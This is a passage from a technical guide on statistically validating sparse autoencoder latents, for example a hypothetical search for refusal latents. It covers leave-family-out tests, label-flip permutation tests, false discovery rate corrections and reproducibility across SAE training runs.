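The order of the filters also matters. Suppose the researcher first keeps the 50 latents with the largest average differences and then checks their signs. If responses are equally strong, the latents with the most one-sided counts have the largest differences. The 50 would include about three useless latents with a ten-to-zero split, 29 with nine to one and 18 with eight to two. About 64% of the shortlist would pass the 90% rule, which would look like strong support even though these latents made the list by chance.

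RSS avoids the problem because it ranks latents by the size of their changes and ignores sign. Like support, that size gives no information about the signs of a useless latent's changes.

### Leaving out one pair

The researcher removes one of the 40 pairs, rescores every latent on the other 39, and repeats this for each pair. This takes only 40 recalculations and identifies the pair responsible for a fragile score.

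Leaving each example out in turn works well for the three invented latents compared earlier. The latent that fired at 100 on a single refused request had the largest average difference, 2.5, but this falls to zero when that request is removed. The latent that fired at 8 on ten requests falls only from 2.0 to 1.85, and the one that fired on all 40 falls from 1.0 to 0.99 at worst.

Leave-one-out is much less informative about signs. If the researcher requires only that the majority sign never reverses, a latent with ten responses can pass with a six-to-four split, because removing any one response leaves a majority of at least five to four. Three quarters of useless latents with ten responses would pass this test.

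A stricter version reapplies the 90% rule after every removal. A latent with nine agreeing responses out of ten then fails, because removing one of the nine leaves eight out of nine, or 89%. Only latents with ten out of ten pass, which reduces the expected number of useless latents that pass from 32 to about three.

But the researcher could have predicted all of these results from the original count. Reapplying the rule adds no new data and is the same as raising the threshold from nine to ten. The higher threshold also removes real latents. The table compares a useless latent with two real ones that have the right sign in 95% and 85% of the pairs where they respond.

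| Rule for ten responses | Useless latent passes | Real latent with 95% agreement passes | Real latent with 85% agreement passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least nine agree | 2.1% | 91% | 54% |
| All ten agree | 0.2% | 60% | 20% |

Suppose 20 of the 1,500 latents are real and have the right sign 95% of the time. The looser rule would return about 18 real latents and 32 useless ones, and the stricter rule about 12 real and three useless. The stricter rule is better for a researcher who can test only a few candidates, while the looser rule suits a first pass before a larger experiment.

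### Leaving out a family

Removing pairs one at a time misses any problem that several pairs share. Suppose ten pairs come from two families, and a latent responds in all ten with the same sign throughout each family. Only two of the ten signs are independent, and those two agree half the time by chance. When they do, the latent scores ten out of ten, and removing any one pair leaves nine out of nine.

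Removing a whole family does not expose this latent if the researcher looks only at the percentage, because the five remaining pairs still agree. The researcher also has to count families, for example by requiring every family's average to have the same sign. If the 1,500 useless latents all responded in all eight families, about 12 of them (0.8%) would still pass.

Removing a whole family is more revealing when applied to the score itself. For example, a latent that responds to weapons might have a difference of 8 in all five weapons pairs and 1 in five other pairs, which gives an average difference of 1.13 across all pairs. Removing one weapons pair lowers this average by 16%, but removing the weapons family lowers it by 87%.

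Medical researchers face the same choice with repeated measurements. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people. For a claim about new patients, these are 30 independent units. Leaving out one segment at a time keeps other segments from the same person in the training data, so a model can do well by recognising the person. Repeating the procedure with different splits of the segments makes the estimate more stable, but it still doesn't measure how well the model works on new patients.

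What to leave out depends on what will be new when someone uses the result. Leaving out single pairs is reasonable for a claim about more requests on the same eight topics. A claim about refusal in general requires leaving out whole families. If all eight families share a writing style, even that will not test whether the result holds in another style.

Agreement in RSS was lower for an unfamiliar method of altering a prompt (89.4%) than for new versions made by familiar methods (95.2%). To test the unfamiliar method, RSS left out one of the five methods and selected on the other four. The 89.4% figure required all four to produce a response, and requiring only three lowered agreement to 84.8%.

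*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applies the idea to classifiers that use SAE latents to detect malicious prompts. It compares each latent's coefficient in the full classifier with its coefficient after one data set is left out. If the coefficient shrinks sharply or changes sign, the latent's usefulness depended on that data set.

Some of these latents recognise a data set, for example by the formatting of emails. Others fire on malicious and harmless prompts in many data sets and are predictive only because of the particular mix of data sets. Leaving out families can catch this second kind, whereas counting the families in which a latent responds would not. A coefficient that shrinks when a family is left out is not conclusive, however, because the classifier may only have shifted weight to a near-duplicate latent.

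### Repeating the search without a family

All the removals so far happen after the researcher has selected the candidates, so they do not undo the removed family's influence on the selection.

The best of 32,768 useless latents typically has a $z$ of 4.1 in 40 pairs, which corresponds to a $d$ of 0.65. Removing any one family of five pairs leaves the expected $d$ at 0.65 in the other 35 and lowers $z$ only to about 3.8. The removed family also has an expected effect of 0.65 when examined alone, but this is not independent confirmation, because the latent reached the top of the ranking partly by scoring well on that family.

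To get an independent test, the researcher has to repeat the whole search without the family:

1. Set aside one family before calculating any scores.
2. Apply every filter and rank all the latents on the other 35 pairs.
3. Record the shortlist and the sign of each latent on it.
4. Check those signs on the five pairs set aside.
5. Repeat for each of the other families.

The highest-scoring irrelevant latent across 35 pairs will have a $d$ of about 0.69, but in the left-out family its expected effect is zero and its responses will match the recorded sign half the time.

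Geneticists learned to do this when they had thousands of genes and few samples. *Gene selection and classification of microarray data using random forest* describes a procedure that divides the samples into ten parts, ranks the genes on nine of them, tests the chosen genes on the tenth and repeats. *A scale space approach for unsupervised feature selection in mass spectra classification* cites an experiment in which researchers selected features on all the data, then cross-validated only the classifier, and got perfect classification on completely fake data.

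*Latent Undertow* (2026) applies the full procedure to probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's activations. It retrains each probe on 28 data sets and tests it on the one left out, repeating this until each of the 29 has been left out. It keeps the cutoff between the two classes fixed at 0.5, because adjusting it for each new data set would use information from the test. In an SAE search, recording each latent's sign in advance also avoids using information from the test.

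Only seven of the 29 data sets contain both classes, so nobody can measure how well a probe separates the classes within any of the other 22. Matched pairs avoid this problem because every family contains both refused and answered requests.

A single family is still a weak test. A latent that responds in ten of 40 pairs, scattered at random, will respond in none of a given family's pairs about 22% of the time, and usually in only one or two. The researcher therefore has to combine results across latents and families, which can bring back the original bias.

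If you keep only the latents shortlisted in all eight runs and average their effects over the eight held-out families, the result is biased upward, because each family is held out of only one run and is used for selection in the other seven. For a latent chosen in every run, this average equals its average over all 40 pairs. Reaching the top 50 of 32,768 useless latents takes a $d$ of about 0.5 in 35 pairs. A latent that does so in every run must also average at least that much in the held-out results, even if its true effect is zero.

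An unbiased average has to include every latent on each run's shortlist, even those that appear only once. This average measures how well the search performs overall. Baygin and colleagues likewise say that validation in general estimates the performance of a complete procedure. To test a particular latent, the researcher needs families that no run has used.

The missing families no longer provide an independent test once they influence the search. If the researcher tries thresholds of 80%, 90% and 100% and keeps the one that does best on those families, the families have become selection data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) points out that neither cross-validation nor the bootstrap prevents this kind of overfitting. Before the paper introduced its reusable holdout, the only known safe approach was to collect a fresh holdout set each time.

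### Real latents that fail

Real latents often depend on context, but consistency filters rely on the assumption that a latent for refusal should behave the same way wherever refusal occurs. *Beyond a Bag of Features* compares a prompt containing a noun with longer prompts that add compatible adjectives, and finds that some latents are active for the plain noun but not for the more specific phrase.

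*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* measures how common such changes are. Putting irrelevant material before a request switched off an average of 47% of the latents that had been active at the same word. Adding punctuation switched off 19%, and substituting words elsewhere in the prompt switched off 13%.

Consistency is measured only over the pairs in which a latent responds. Pairs in which it does not respond leave its consistency unchanged, but with too many of them it can still fail a minimum response rate. The RSS threshold of 0.8 would reject all 1,500 latents in the invented search, since they respond in only a quarter of the pairs. That threshold suits five versions of one prompt better than 40 requests on eight topics.

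Sign reversals are more damaging, and absorption could produce them. Suppose a general refusal latent is weakly active on borderline requests that the model answers and strongly active on most requests that it refuses, but a more specific latent fires in its place on refused weapons requests. The general latent then rises in 35 of the 40 pairs and falls in the five weapons pairs, so its consistency is 87.5% and it fails the 90% rule.

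Leaving out families helps to identify this case. Without the weapons family, the latent's consistency is 100%. If the five reversals were scattered at random over the 40 pairs, the chance of all five falling in the same family would be about 1 in 82,000. A latent that fails because of a single family is worth examining, whereas one with reversals across many families probably isn't a refusal latent. The researcher should then test the explanation on new weapons requests, because dropping an inconvenient family also selects on the results.

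At a later stage, Nourbakhsh and colleagues estimated how strongly each shortlisted latent's decoder direction pushes the model towards the right answer or the strongest wrong one. They kept latents that pushed consistently in one direction, and also some with large effects in mixed directions.

Changing the activations of the resulting latents still pushed the model's answer in different directions depending on the prompt template and the order of the options. The signs of these effects were not detectably more consistent than those for randomly chosen active latents. Every latent had passed the 0.60 threshold for predicting errors in a consistent direction, but that threshold did not test whether changing the latent had a consistent effect.

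## Estimate how many survivors chance alone would give

Suppose the invented refusal search ends with 12 survivors. Each responded in ten pairs, with the same sign each time, and passed every other filter. Some may have passed by chance. To estimate how many, the researcher needs an error rate for the whole chain of filters, which the error rates of the separate filters do not provide.

Multiplying the filters' separate pass rates underestimates the number of chance survivors, because the filters pass many of the same latents. When responses are equally strong, the same 32 or so useless latents pass both the bootstrap and the 90% sign rule, while multiplying the two rates would predict fewer than one.

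Filtering the results of a method with a known error rate can also fail, because the filter can change that rate. *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov, 2018) gives an example with six findings, one of them false. A filter that keeps only the most specific findings leaves three, including the false one, so the false share doubles from 1/6 to 1/3. A researcher who keeps the most specific of several related latents could have the same problem. A limit on the chance of making any false discovery still holds after filtering, because removing entries from a list with no false ones cannot add any.

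### Rerun the search with flipped labels

A more general solution is to create data in which no latent can be linked to refusal and run the same search on it. With matched pairs, this only requires swapping the labels "refused" and "answered" at random:

1. Write down every rule of the search before starting.
2. Toss a coin for each family. On heads, swap the two labels in all five of its pairs.
3. Rerun every step that uses the labels, including any choice of token position or threshold.
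4. Count the survivors.
5. Repeat with new coin tosses, then divide the average count by the number of survivors in the real search.

Each set of coin tosses applies to all the latents at once, so latents that fire together in the real data still fire together in the flipped data. The language model and the support filter don't have to run again, because neither uses the labels.

If the flipped searches return three survivors on average, the estimated false discovery rate is

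$$\frac{3}{12} = 25\%.$$

About three of the 12 are probably false, but the estimate does not identify which. The estimate is slightly too high because real latents sometimes survive the flips. If the other nine are real and their responses are scattered at random over the pairs, they add about 0.3 to the average count.

The estimate applies only to the dictionary the researcher searched. A dictionary four times as wide, with the same share of latents at each support, would have 6,000 latents with ten responses and return about 12 survivors by chance. Finding 12 survivors in it would be no evidence of a refusal latent. If the wider dictionary contained the same nine real latents, the search would return about 21 survivors, and more than half would be false.

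The researcher should also record how often a flipped search returns at least 12 survivors. If the useless latents are independent, this happens about once in 17,000 searches. If they come in groups of 12 that always fire together, the average is still three survivors, but 22% of flipped searches return 12 or more. The estimated rate is 25% in both cases, but the 12 survivors are good evidence that the search found something only if the useless latents are independent.

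### Flip whole families

The coin tosses have to apply to independent units. Flipping pairs one at a time makes the ten signs of each latent independent, even if they weren't in the real data, so it would give an average of about three survivors however similar the pairs in a family are. If all 1,500 latents are useless but each keeps the same sign within each of the eight families, about 12 will survive by chance, as in the earlier example. Flipping whole families would give an estimate of about 12, while flipping pairs would still give about three and wrongly suggest that nine of the 12 survivors were real.

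With eight families there are only $2^8 = 256$ ways to assign the flips, so the researcher can try them all. If either direction counts, the p-value for the number of survivors can't fall below 2/256, or about 0.008, which is also the limit for a single latent that responds in all eight families. Writing more prompts for the same families doesn't lower this limit, but using twelve families would lower it to about 0.0005.

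It is even harder to show that a particular latent is not a chance result. If the latents are independent, about 95% of flipped searches contain at least one with perfect agreement, so perfect agreement alone does not rule out chance.

With many families, the researcher has to sample the flips. If $b$ of $B$ random flips do at least as well as the real search, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}.$$

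The added 1s count the real arrangement as one of the possible arrangements, so the p-value can never be zero. *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection* (2026) proves that this version is valid when the labels are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would make no systematic difference if there were no effect.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* includes a shuffle of this kind for the study of philosophical language in Qwen3-1.7B. The largest difference in average activation among about 32,000 latents averaged 1.43 across 200 shuffles (95% interval 0.60 to 3.34), compared with 31.55 in the real data. However, the shuffles moved individual answers between groups, and the answers came from only 40 prompts.

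This makes the shuffled differences too small. Suppose a latent fires equally strongly on all 100 answers to one practical prompt and nowhere else. Shuffling whole prompts keeps those answers together and always produces a difference of about a twentieth of the latent's activation. Shuffling single answers spreads them over both groups, which typically makes the difference about a tenth as large. The real maximum was 22 times the shuffled average, so at least one latent probably responds to the type of question, but the factor of 22 overstates the margin.

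### Include every choice in the rerun

A shuffle test makes the evidence look too strong if the researcher used the labels before shuffling them. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) studies 75 social roles, from individual to large-scale, that a language model seemed to arrange along a single direction. The evidence for this ordering was strong when the researchers kept the direction fixed and shuffled only the labels, but weaker when they rebuilt the direction after each shuffle. They had built the original direction from roles at both ends of the scale, a method that would have produced some ordering even with shuffled labels.

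*Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) applies the stricter approach to a classifier that reads a model's internal states. In each of 1,000 shuffles, it gives all the items from one scenario the same relabelling. Where it uses the labels to choose a classifier setting, it chooses that setting again within each shuffle. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) swaps labels within matched pairs and repeats its selection step each time. It records "not testable" instead of a negative result when a target does not meet the conditions for the test. An SAE search should do the same for latents with too little support.

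### Confounds disappear from shuffled data too

Shuffling the labels breaks their link to everything in the prompts, including any confound. If every refused request contains the word "weapon", a latent for that word will score very well on the real data but no better than other latents on the shuffled data, so it will seem to be one of the nine real survivors. The 25% estimate covers only chance survivors, so the share of survivors unrelated to refusal could be much higher.

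*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured a similar gap in SAEs from two small Pythia models. The researchers matched each latent to the next token that was most over-represented when the latent fired. This method rejected all 16 artificial control latents, such as random directions and scrambled copies. The researchers then removed the contributions of 405 strongly matched latents, one at a time. For 45% of these, removal harmed the prediction of the matched token more than other predictions, compared with 0.5% of control latents with similar activity.

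The matches were therefore informative, but more than half had no support from the second test. Some of those may still be correct, because the second test could have missed small effects. Sixteen controls are also very few for estimating an error rate. Even if they were a random sample of useless latents, zero passes out of 16 would be compatible with a pass rate of up to 17%.

### Corrections based on p-values

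The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure, like the Bonferroni correction, needs only a p-value for each latent. Bonferroni works however the latents depend on each other. BH limits the false discovery rate instead of the chance of any false hit. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{qk}{m},$$

where $q$ is the target rate. It then accepts the first $k$ latents.

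Rearranging the condition gives $m\,p_{(k)}/k \le q$. The left side is the expected number of false hits divided by the number of hits, the same ratio that the flipped searches estimate. In the running example, a latent with ten agreeing responses has a p-value of about 0.002. If 12 of the 1,500 latents are like this, BH accepts all 12 at a target of 25% and none at 10%.

| Method | Assumption about dependence | Latents with perfect agreement needed among 1,500 |
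|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni at 5% | None | No number is enough |
| BH at 10% | Independent or positively dependent | 30 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli at 10% | None | 232 |

The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure is a version of BH that allows for any dependence between the tests, which makes it almost eight times as strict as BH here. All three methods also need valid p-values, and the p-values in this example are valid only if the pairs are independent.

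Katsevich and colleagues adapt BH for results that will be filtered. Their method, Focused BH, applies the filter at every possible threshold and divides the expected number of false hits before filtering by the number of hits left afterward. Suppose 40 of 1,500 latents have p-values below 0.002. We would expect about three by chance, so the estimated false discovery rate is 7.5%. If the researcher then keeps one latent from each group of near-duplicates and 15 remain, the estimate rises to 20%.

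Focused BH controls the false discovery rate if the p-values are positively dependent and the filter is monotonic, meaning that adding hits or lowering their p-values never reduces the number of hits it keeps. A filter that keeps one latent per group is monotonic if the groups are fixed in advance, because extra hits cannot reduce the number of groups that contain a hit.

Guo and colleagues used BH to select latents from their importance scores, separately for each task. They point out that controlling selection errors this way does not test the effect of intervening on the latents.

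### Knockoffs

The knockoff method adds a synthetic copy of every latent to the data. The copies are generated without using the labels, but they have the same correlations with each other and with the other latents as the originals do. A classifier is then trained on both sets. For each latent $j$, the statistic $W_j$ is the size of the original's coefficient minus the size of the copy's.

A useless latent is equally likely to have a positive or a negative $W_j$. The number of strongly negative values therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are there by chance. The usual rule chooses the smallest threshold $t$ for which

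$$\frac{1 + \text{number of latents with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number of latents with } W_j \ge t} \le q.$$

Because of the 1 in the numerator, the method selects either at least $1/q$ latents or none. At a target of 10%, the minimum is ten.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* applied this to sentiment in the language model Pythia-70M. The study used 4,096 movie-review sentences from SST-2, each labelled positive or negative, and kept the 512 of the SAE's 32,768 latents with the highest average activation. At a target of 10%, the method selected 129 latents with a $W_j$ of at least 0.158. About 13 of these would be false on average if the method's assumptions held.

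The study concludes that about 25% of the examined latents carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious. The second conclusion does not follow, since the method may miss a real latent whose signal is weak. Two near-duplicates can also each look unnecessary, because the method tests whether a latent adds information beyond what the other 511 supply.

The study appears to have missed some latents with a real association. Of the 512 statistics, 332 were positive and 180 were not. Useless latents should be divided equally between positive and negative, so at most about 180 of the positive ones should be useless. That leaves at least about 150 with a real association, compared with the 116 expected among the 129 selected. About half of all useless latents will also have negative statistics, so a negative statistic is not evidence that a latent is "actively misleading",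 as the study describes the most negative ones.

The guarantee also depends on realistic copies. The study drew them from a normal distribution, but SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. The third-ranked latent fired on only 5.2% of sentences. If it always fired at the same strength, a normally distributed copy with the same mean and variance would be negative 41% of the time and never exactly zero. The classifier could then treat an original and its copy differently even if the latent were unrelated to sentiment, so the real false discovery rate could be above or below 10%. According to the introduction, the method does not assume normality, but according to the abstract, the guarantee relies on a normal approximation.

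Two other results support the selection less than they seem to. The selected and rejected latents differ by a Cohen's $d$ of 1.79, but they were separated by a threshold on the same statistic, and splitting normally distributed noise at the same point would give a $d$ of about 2.7. The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% was measured on its training sentences. The main text attributes this figure to a classifier that uses all the latents and their copies, 1,024 inputs in total. An ordinary linear classifier with that many inputs of pure noise would get about 72% of 4,096 training sentences right. A figure caption instead attributes the 77.4% to the selected latents alone, for which noise would give about 57%.

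The study used a single seed to generate its random copies. Another seed would give different statistics and probably a somewhat different list. Repeating the procedure with many seeds and measuring accuracy on new sentences would have shown how much of the result was stable.

### E-values and ablation

An e-value measures evidence as the return on a bet. The researcher starts with 1 unit and makes bets that are fair or worse if the latent is useless. In that case, the expected total is at most 1, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This holds even if the researcher checks after every prompt and stops as soon as the result looks good, which would invalidate an ordinary p-value.

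Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* uses e-values to test whether a latent is necessary for a behaviour. The e-values come from bets on the effect of ablation, which removes a latent's contribution. e-BH, a version of BH for e-values, then controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between latents. With $K$ candidates and a target rate of $\alpha$, it accepts the top $k$ if each has an e-value of at least $K/(\alpha k)$.

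Khera tested 89 candidates in GPT-2 small on the task of identifying the indirect object of a sentence. At a target of 5%, the method accepted six. By the formula above, each needed an e-value of at least 297. In a simple version of the bet, the total rises by half whenever removing the latent does more harm than removing a control, and otherwise falls by half. If removing the latent does more harm in 90% of these comparisons, the total would typically reach 297 after about 19 prompts.

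Five of the six accepted latents had published interpretations that matched the task. Knockoffs with a normal approximation found no latents on the same data. That comparison may be unfair, because the usual knockoff rule cannot select fewer than 20 latents at a target of 5%. In a synthetic task with known answers, Khera's method made no false discoveries in ten runs.

The correction covers only the 89 candidates and remains valid if the researcher chose them without using the prompts used to test the ablations. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) presents a related method that gives confidence intervals for the size of an intervention's effect. These intervals stay valid while the experiment is running. In tests on GPT-2 small, the method showed that some apparent differences between methods were not statistically supported.

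### Allowing a few false hits

In *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, Carlson (2025) limits the chance of making $k$ or more false discoveries. With $k=1$ this is the same kind of limit as Bonferroni's, and a larger $k$ allows a longer list. To simulate results with no effect, the method gives each text a random weight and recalculates every latent's score. It repeats this 10,000 times, records the $k$th largest score each time, and accepts latents whose real scores exceed 95% of those values. Because every latent in a text gets the same weight, the simulation preserves the correlations between latents.

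Carlson applied this to 1,033 written answers from an experiment on political dissent. Participants explained why someone had joined a campaign against defunding the police, and the experiment varied whether a tweet suggested that the person had read an article first. An SAE for Gemma-2-2B had 12,005 latents that fired on at least one answer. With $k=1$, the method found two latents that differed between the groups, both related to articles, and with $k=5$ it found 11. The chance that five or more of the 11 are false should be below 5%.

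Most of the gain came from raising $k$. A Bonferroni correction would have accepted the same two latents as the stricter version. About 1.2 of 12,005 useless latents would score at least as high as the weakest of the 11 by chance, so the estimated false discovery rate is 11%. Seven of the labels mention articles, so the list contains fewer than 11 separate findings.

The method requires independent texts but no particular dependence between latents. Its guarantee holds in the limit of large samples, when

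$$\frac{k^8 (\ln pn)^5}{n}$$

is close to zero, where $p$ is the number of latents and $n$ the number of texts. In this experiment the value is about 1,100 for $k=1$ and 440 million for $k=5$. The results may still be right, but the theorem does not establish that at this sample size. Latents that fire on only a few answers are the greatest concern, as with the ordinary bootstrap.

### Testing survivors on held-out data

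A researcher with enough data can test only the survivors on new prompts and so avoid correcting for the whole dictionary. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) do this in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. Their method, HypotheSAEs, looks for properties of texts that predict an outcome. They train an SAE on text embeddings, vectors that each summarise a whole text, and use the lasso to select a fixed number of predictive latents. A language model then describes each latent in words, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked".

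The final test uses the description instead of the latent. Another language model marks which held-out texts fit the description, and the researchers check whether those marks predict the outcome. This catches bad descriptions as well as chance hits. Movva and colleagues also prove a limit on how much predictive power a good description can lose. For a rare concept, replacing the latent with a description that matches it with at least 90% precision and recall changes the difference in average outcome by at most about ten percentage points.

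They tested 60 descriptions on headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress, using 4,400 to 12,000 held-out examples per data set. Forty-five were significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods. If all 60 had been useless, about three would have passed an uncorrected 5% test. But the held-out texts came from the same sources as the training texts, so any confound in those sources would also be in the test.

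In the refusal search, the researcher would have to write new families for such a test. With only 12 survivors to test, the Bonferroni threshold is $0.05/12 \approx 0.004$. Because each survivor's direction is already fixed, agreement in eight new families would meet that threshold. Correcting for all 32,768 latents would require agreement in 21. A latent that responds in a quarter of pairs will not respond at all in about a quarter of five-pair families, so the researcher would need to write about 11 families to expect responses in eight.

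## Check the candidate against other dictionaries and random ones

Every filter so far varies the prompts and keeps the dictionary fixed. The 12 refusal latents that survived could respond correctly to new families of prompts and still exist only because of how one training run divided up the model's activations. To check this, the researcher can train a second SAE on the same layer from a different random initialization and look for the same latents there.

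This test is meant to detect dictionary artefacts. It does not detect confounds, because a latent for the word "weapon" will probably appear in both dictionaries, or sampling accidents, unless the researcher also writes new prompts. Suppose a useless latent gets a $z$ of 4.1 by luck in the 40 pairs, and its counterpart in the second dictionary responds to the same prompts with a correlation of 0.9. The counterpart's expected $z$ is then about 3.7, which looks like a replication but results from the same accident.

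### Matching latents between dictionaries

Latents are numbered arbitrarily, so latent 500 in one dictionary has no connection with latent 500 in another. Researchers match latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent with the most similar latent in the other dictionary, even if that latent already has a partner. One-to-one matching uses each latent only once and chooses the pairs with the highest total similarity.

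The two methods differ when a dictionary contains near-duplicates. If two latents both resemble the same latent in the other dictionary, nearest-neighbour matching pairs both with it, while one-to-one matching leaves one with a poor match. In practice the choice rarely matters. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and got nearly identical sets of matched latents.

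A pair usually counts as a match if its similarity is at least 0.7, a value that random directions almost never reach by chance. In GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream, a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.14 with the closest of 16,384 other random directions.

But 0.7 is a loose standard for calling two latents the same. If latents A and C each have a similarity of 0.7 with latent B, the similarity between A and C can be as low as

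$$2 \times 0.7^2 - 1 = -0.02,$$

so A and C may be at right angles. A higher threshold avoids this but finds fewer matches. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised it, the share of reproducible latents fell in every type of SAE they tested, although the ranking of the types stayed the same. A percentage of "shared" latents therefore means little without the threshold.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) use a stricter rule. They match encoder directions and decoder directions separately, and count a latent as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

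### How much of a dictionary reappears

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 131,000 latents each on the same feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random initialization. By this rule, the two SAEs shared only 30% of their latents. In a smaller model, Pythia 160M, two SAEs with 32,768 latents each shared 42%. Some of the rest had counterparts in seven more SAEs trained on Pythia, but about 35% of latents still appeared in only one of the nine.

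The overlap shrank as dictionaries got wider and as more latents were active at once, and it grew with longer training. The widest dictionaries, which offer the most candidates, may therefore contain the largest share of latents specific to one training run.

A latent can have an accurate label but no close counterpart in another run. An automatic label described one Pythia latent as responding to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and it predicted the latent's activity with an accuracy of 0.865. The latent's partner in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and a label about characters embedded in longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose this example to make the point, but latents that appeared in more runs had better labels on average.

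### Unstable latents in stable subspaces

With only two runs, a latent either reappears or does not. Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each latent reappears by training 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They took one SAE as the reference and counted how many of the other 95 contained a match for each of its latents:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a match for latent } i}{95}.$$

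The average rate was about 0.75. Around 52% of latents were stable, with a rate of at least 0.95, and 10% were unstable, with a rate of at most 0.05. One extra run cannot reliably classify the 38% in between. A latent with a rate of 0.6 passes a single comparison 60% of the time, but passes four in a row only 13% of the time.

Stable and unstable latents responded to different things. Among latents with reasonably accurate automatic labels, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. Unstable latents also fired less than half as often as stable ones. Removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their lower activity.

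Unstable latents are more than noise, however. The main directions spanned by the unstable latents of one SAE also described the unstable latents in the others well. Different runs may therefore find the same region of activation space but divide it differently, just as two runs could place their latents at different points on the ring of month names described earlier.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They note that this is one way instability can arise, and that unstable latents in real models may have other causes.

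The shared region is also large. Its effective dimension, a measure of how many directions the latents use, was 59 to 65% of the full 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500. The figure for stable latents was about 80%, though part of the difference may be because there were five times as many stable latents. The region is so large that a researcher learns little about a particular candidate from finding it there. If a refusal latent has no counterpart in a second dictionary, the researcher can still test whether several latents in that dictionary together separate refused from answered requests.

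### Sparsity and stability

The number of active latents per token strongly affects stability. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs at each of three sparsity levels on Pythia 70M. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs. The stable share of the dictionary was 64.2% with 64 active latents, 55.7% with 128, and 3.4% with 256.

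The last figure exaggerates the drop, because only 21% of the latents in that dictionary fired often enough to analyse. About 16% of those were stable. Lim and colleagues also replaced the threshold of 0.7 with one based on the similarity between random latents, which raised the match rate at 256 active latents from 1–4% to 13–15%. Both corrected figures are still far below those for the sparser dictionaries. But 256 is half the number of dimensions in this model, so the result mainly concerns codes that are hardly sparse. Gerasimov and colleagues saw the stable share in GPT-2 fall only from 62% to 50% as the number of active latents rose from 32 to 80, a more ordinary range.

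| Study | Model | Latents | Match required in | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | One other run, by encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | One other run, by encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 64 active | 16,384 | At least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, 64 active | 8,192 | Both of two other runs | 64% |
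| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, 256 active | 8,192 | Both of two other runs | 3% |

The studies differ in model, layer and matching rule as well as width, so the table does not isolate the effect of any one of them. In Lim's and Gerasimov's studies, all runs used the training text in the same order, which probably makes their latents easier to match.

### Predicting stability from one run

Lim and colleagues also tested whether stable latents could be identified from a single run. They trained a simple classifier on six statistics: how often a latent fires, how strongly it fires, how much it contributes to the reconstruction, the length of its encoder vector, its encoder bias, and neighbour crowding. Crowding is the average similarity between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

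At 64 active latents, the classifier separated stable from unstable latents with an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.816 for crowding alone and 0.610 for firing frequency alone. Lim and colleagues left out ambiguous latents, which matched in one run but not the other, so the classifier would probably do less well on an arbitrary candidate.

Latents in crowded regions were more stable, which surprised Lim and colleagues because they had expected crowding to leave more freedom to choose different directions. Crowded latents might match more easily because some other latent always lies nearby, so they compared when the matched latents fired. The median correlation was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the next most similar latent, so the matches were genuine.

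This result may still be compatible with the shared subspaces in GPT-2. The roughly 1,600 unstable latents there were spread over about 450 dimensions or more, so they were not necessarily crowded.

### More consistent dictionaries

Low agreement results partly from how researchers train SAEs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that the field can achieve consistency between runs and should aim for it.

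The GPT-2 experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues give this some support. In SAEs with the older ReLU encoder and a penalty on total activation, 81% of latents were stable and only 0.3% were unstable, but these SAEs explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs at similar sparsity. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate firing threshold for each latent, had a better trade-off. With about 90% of the variance explained, 60% of their latents were stable, compared with 50% for TopK. Longer training alone did not solve the problem, since about 8% of TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

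Gerasimov and colleagues got better results by combining runs. They pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and used the most reproducible ones to start a new SAE. After brief further training, the new dictionary had far fewer unstable latents and reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. A researcher who can train several SAEs could search a dictionary like this and avoid many latents that appear in only one run.

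### Massive activations

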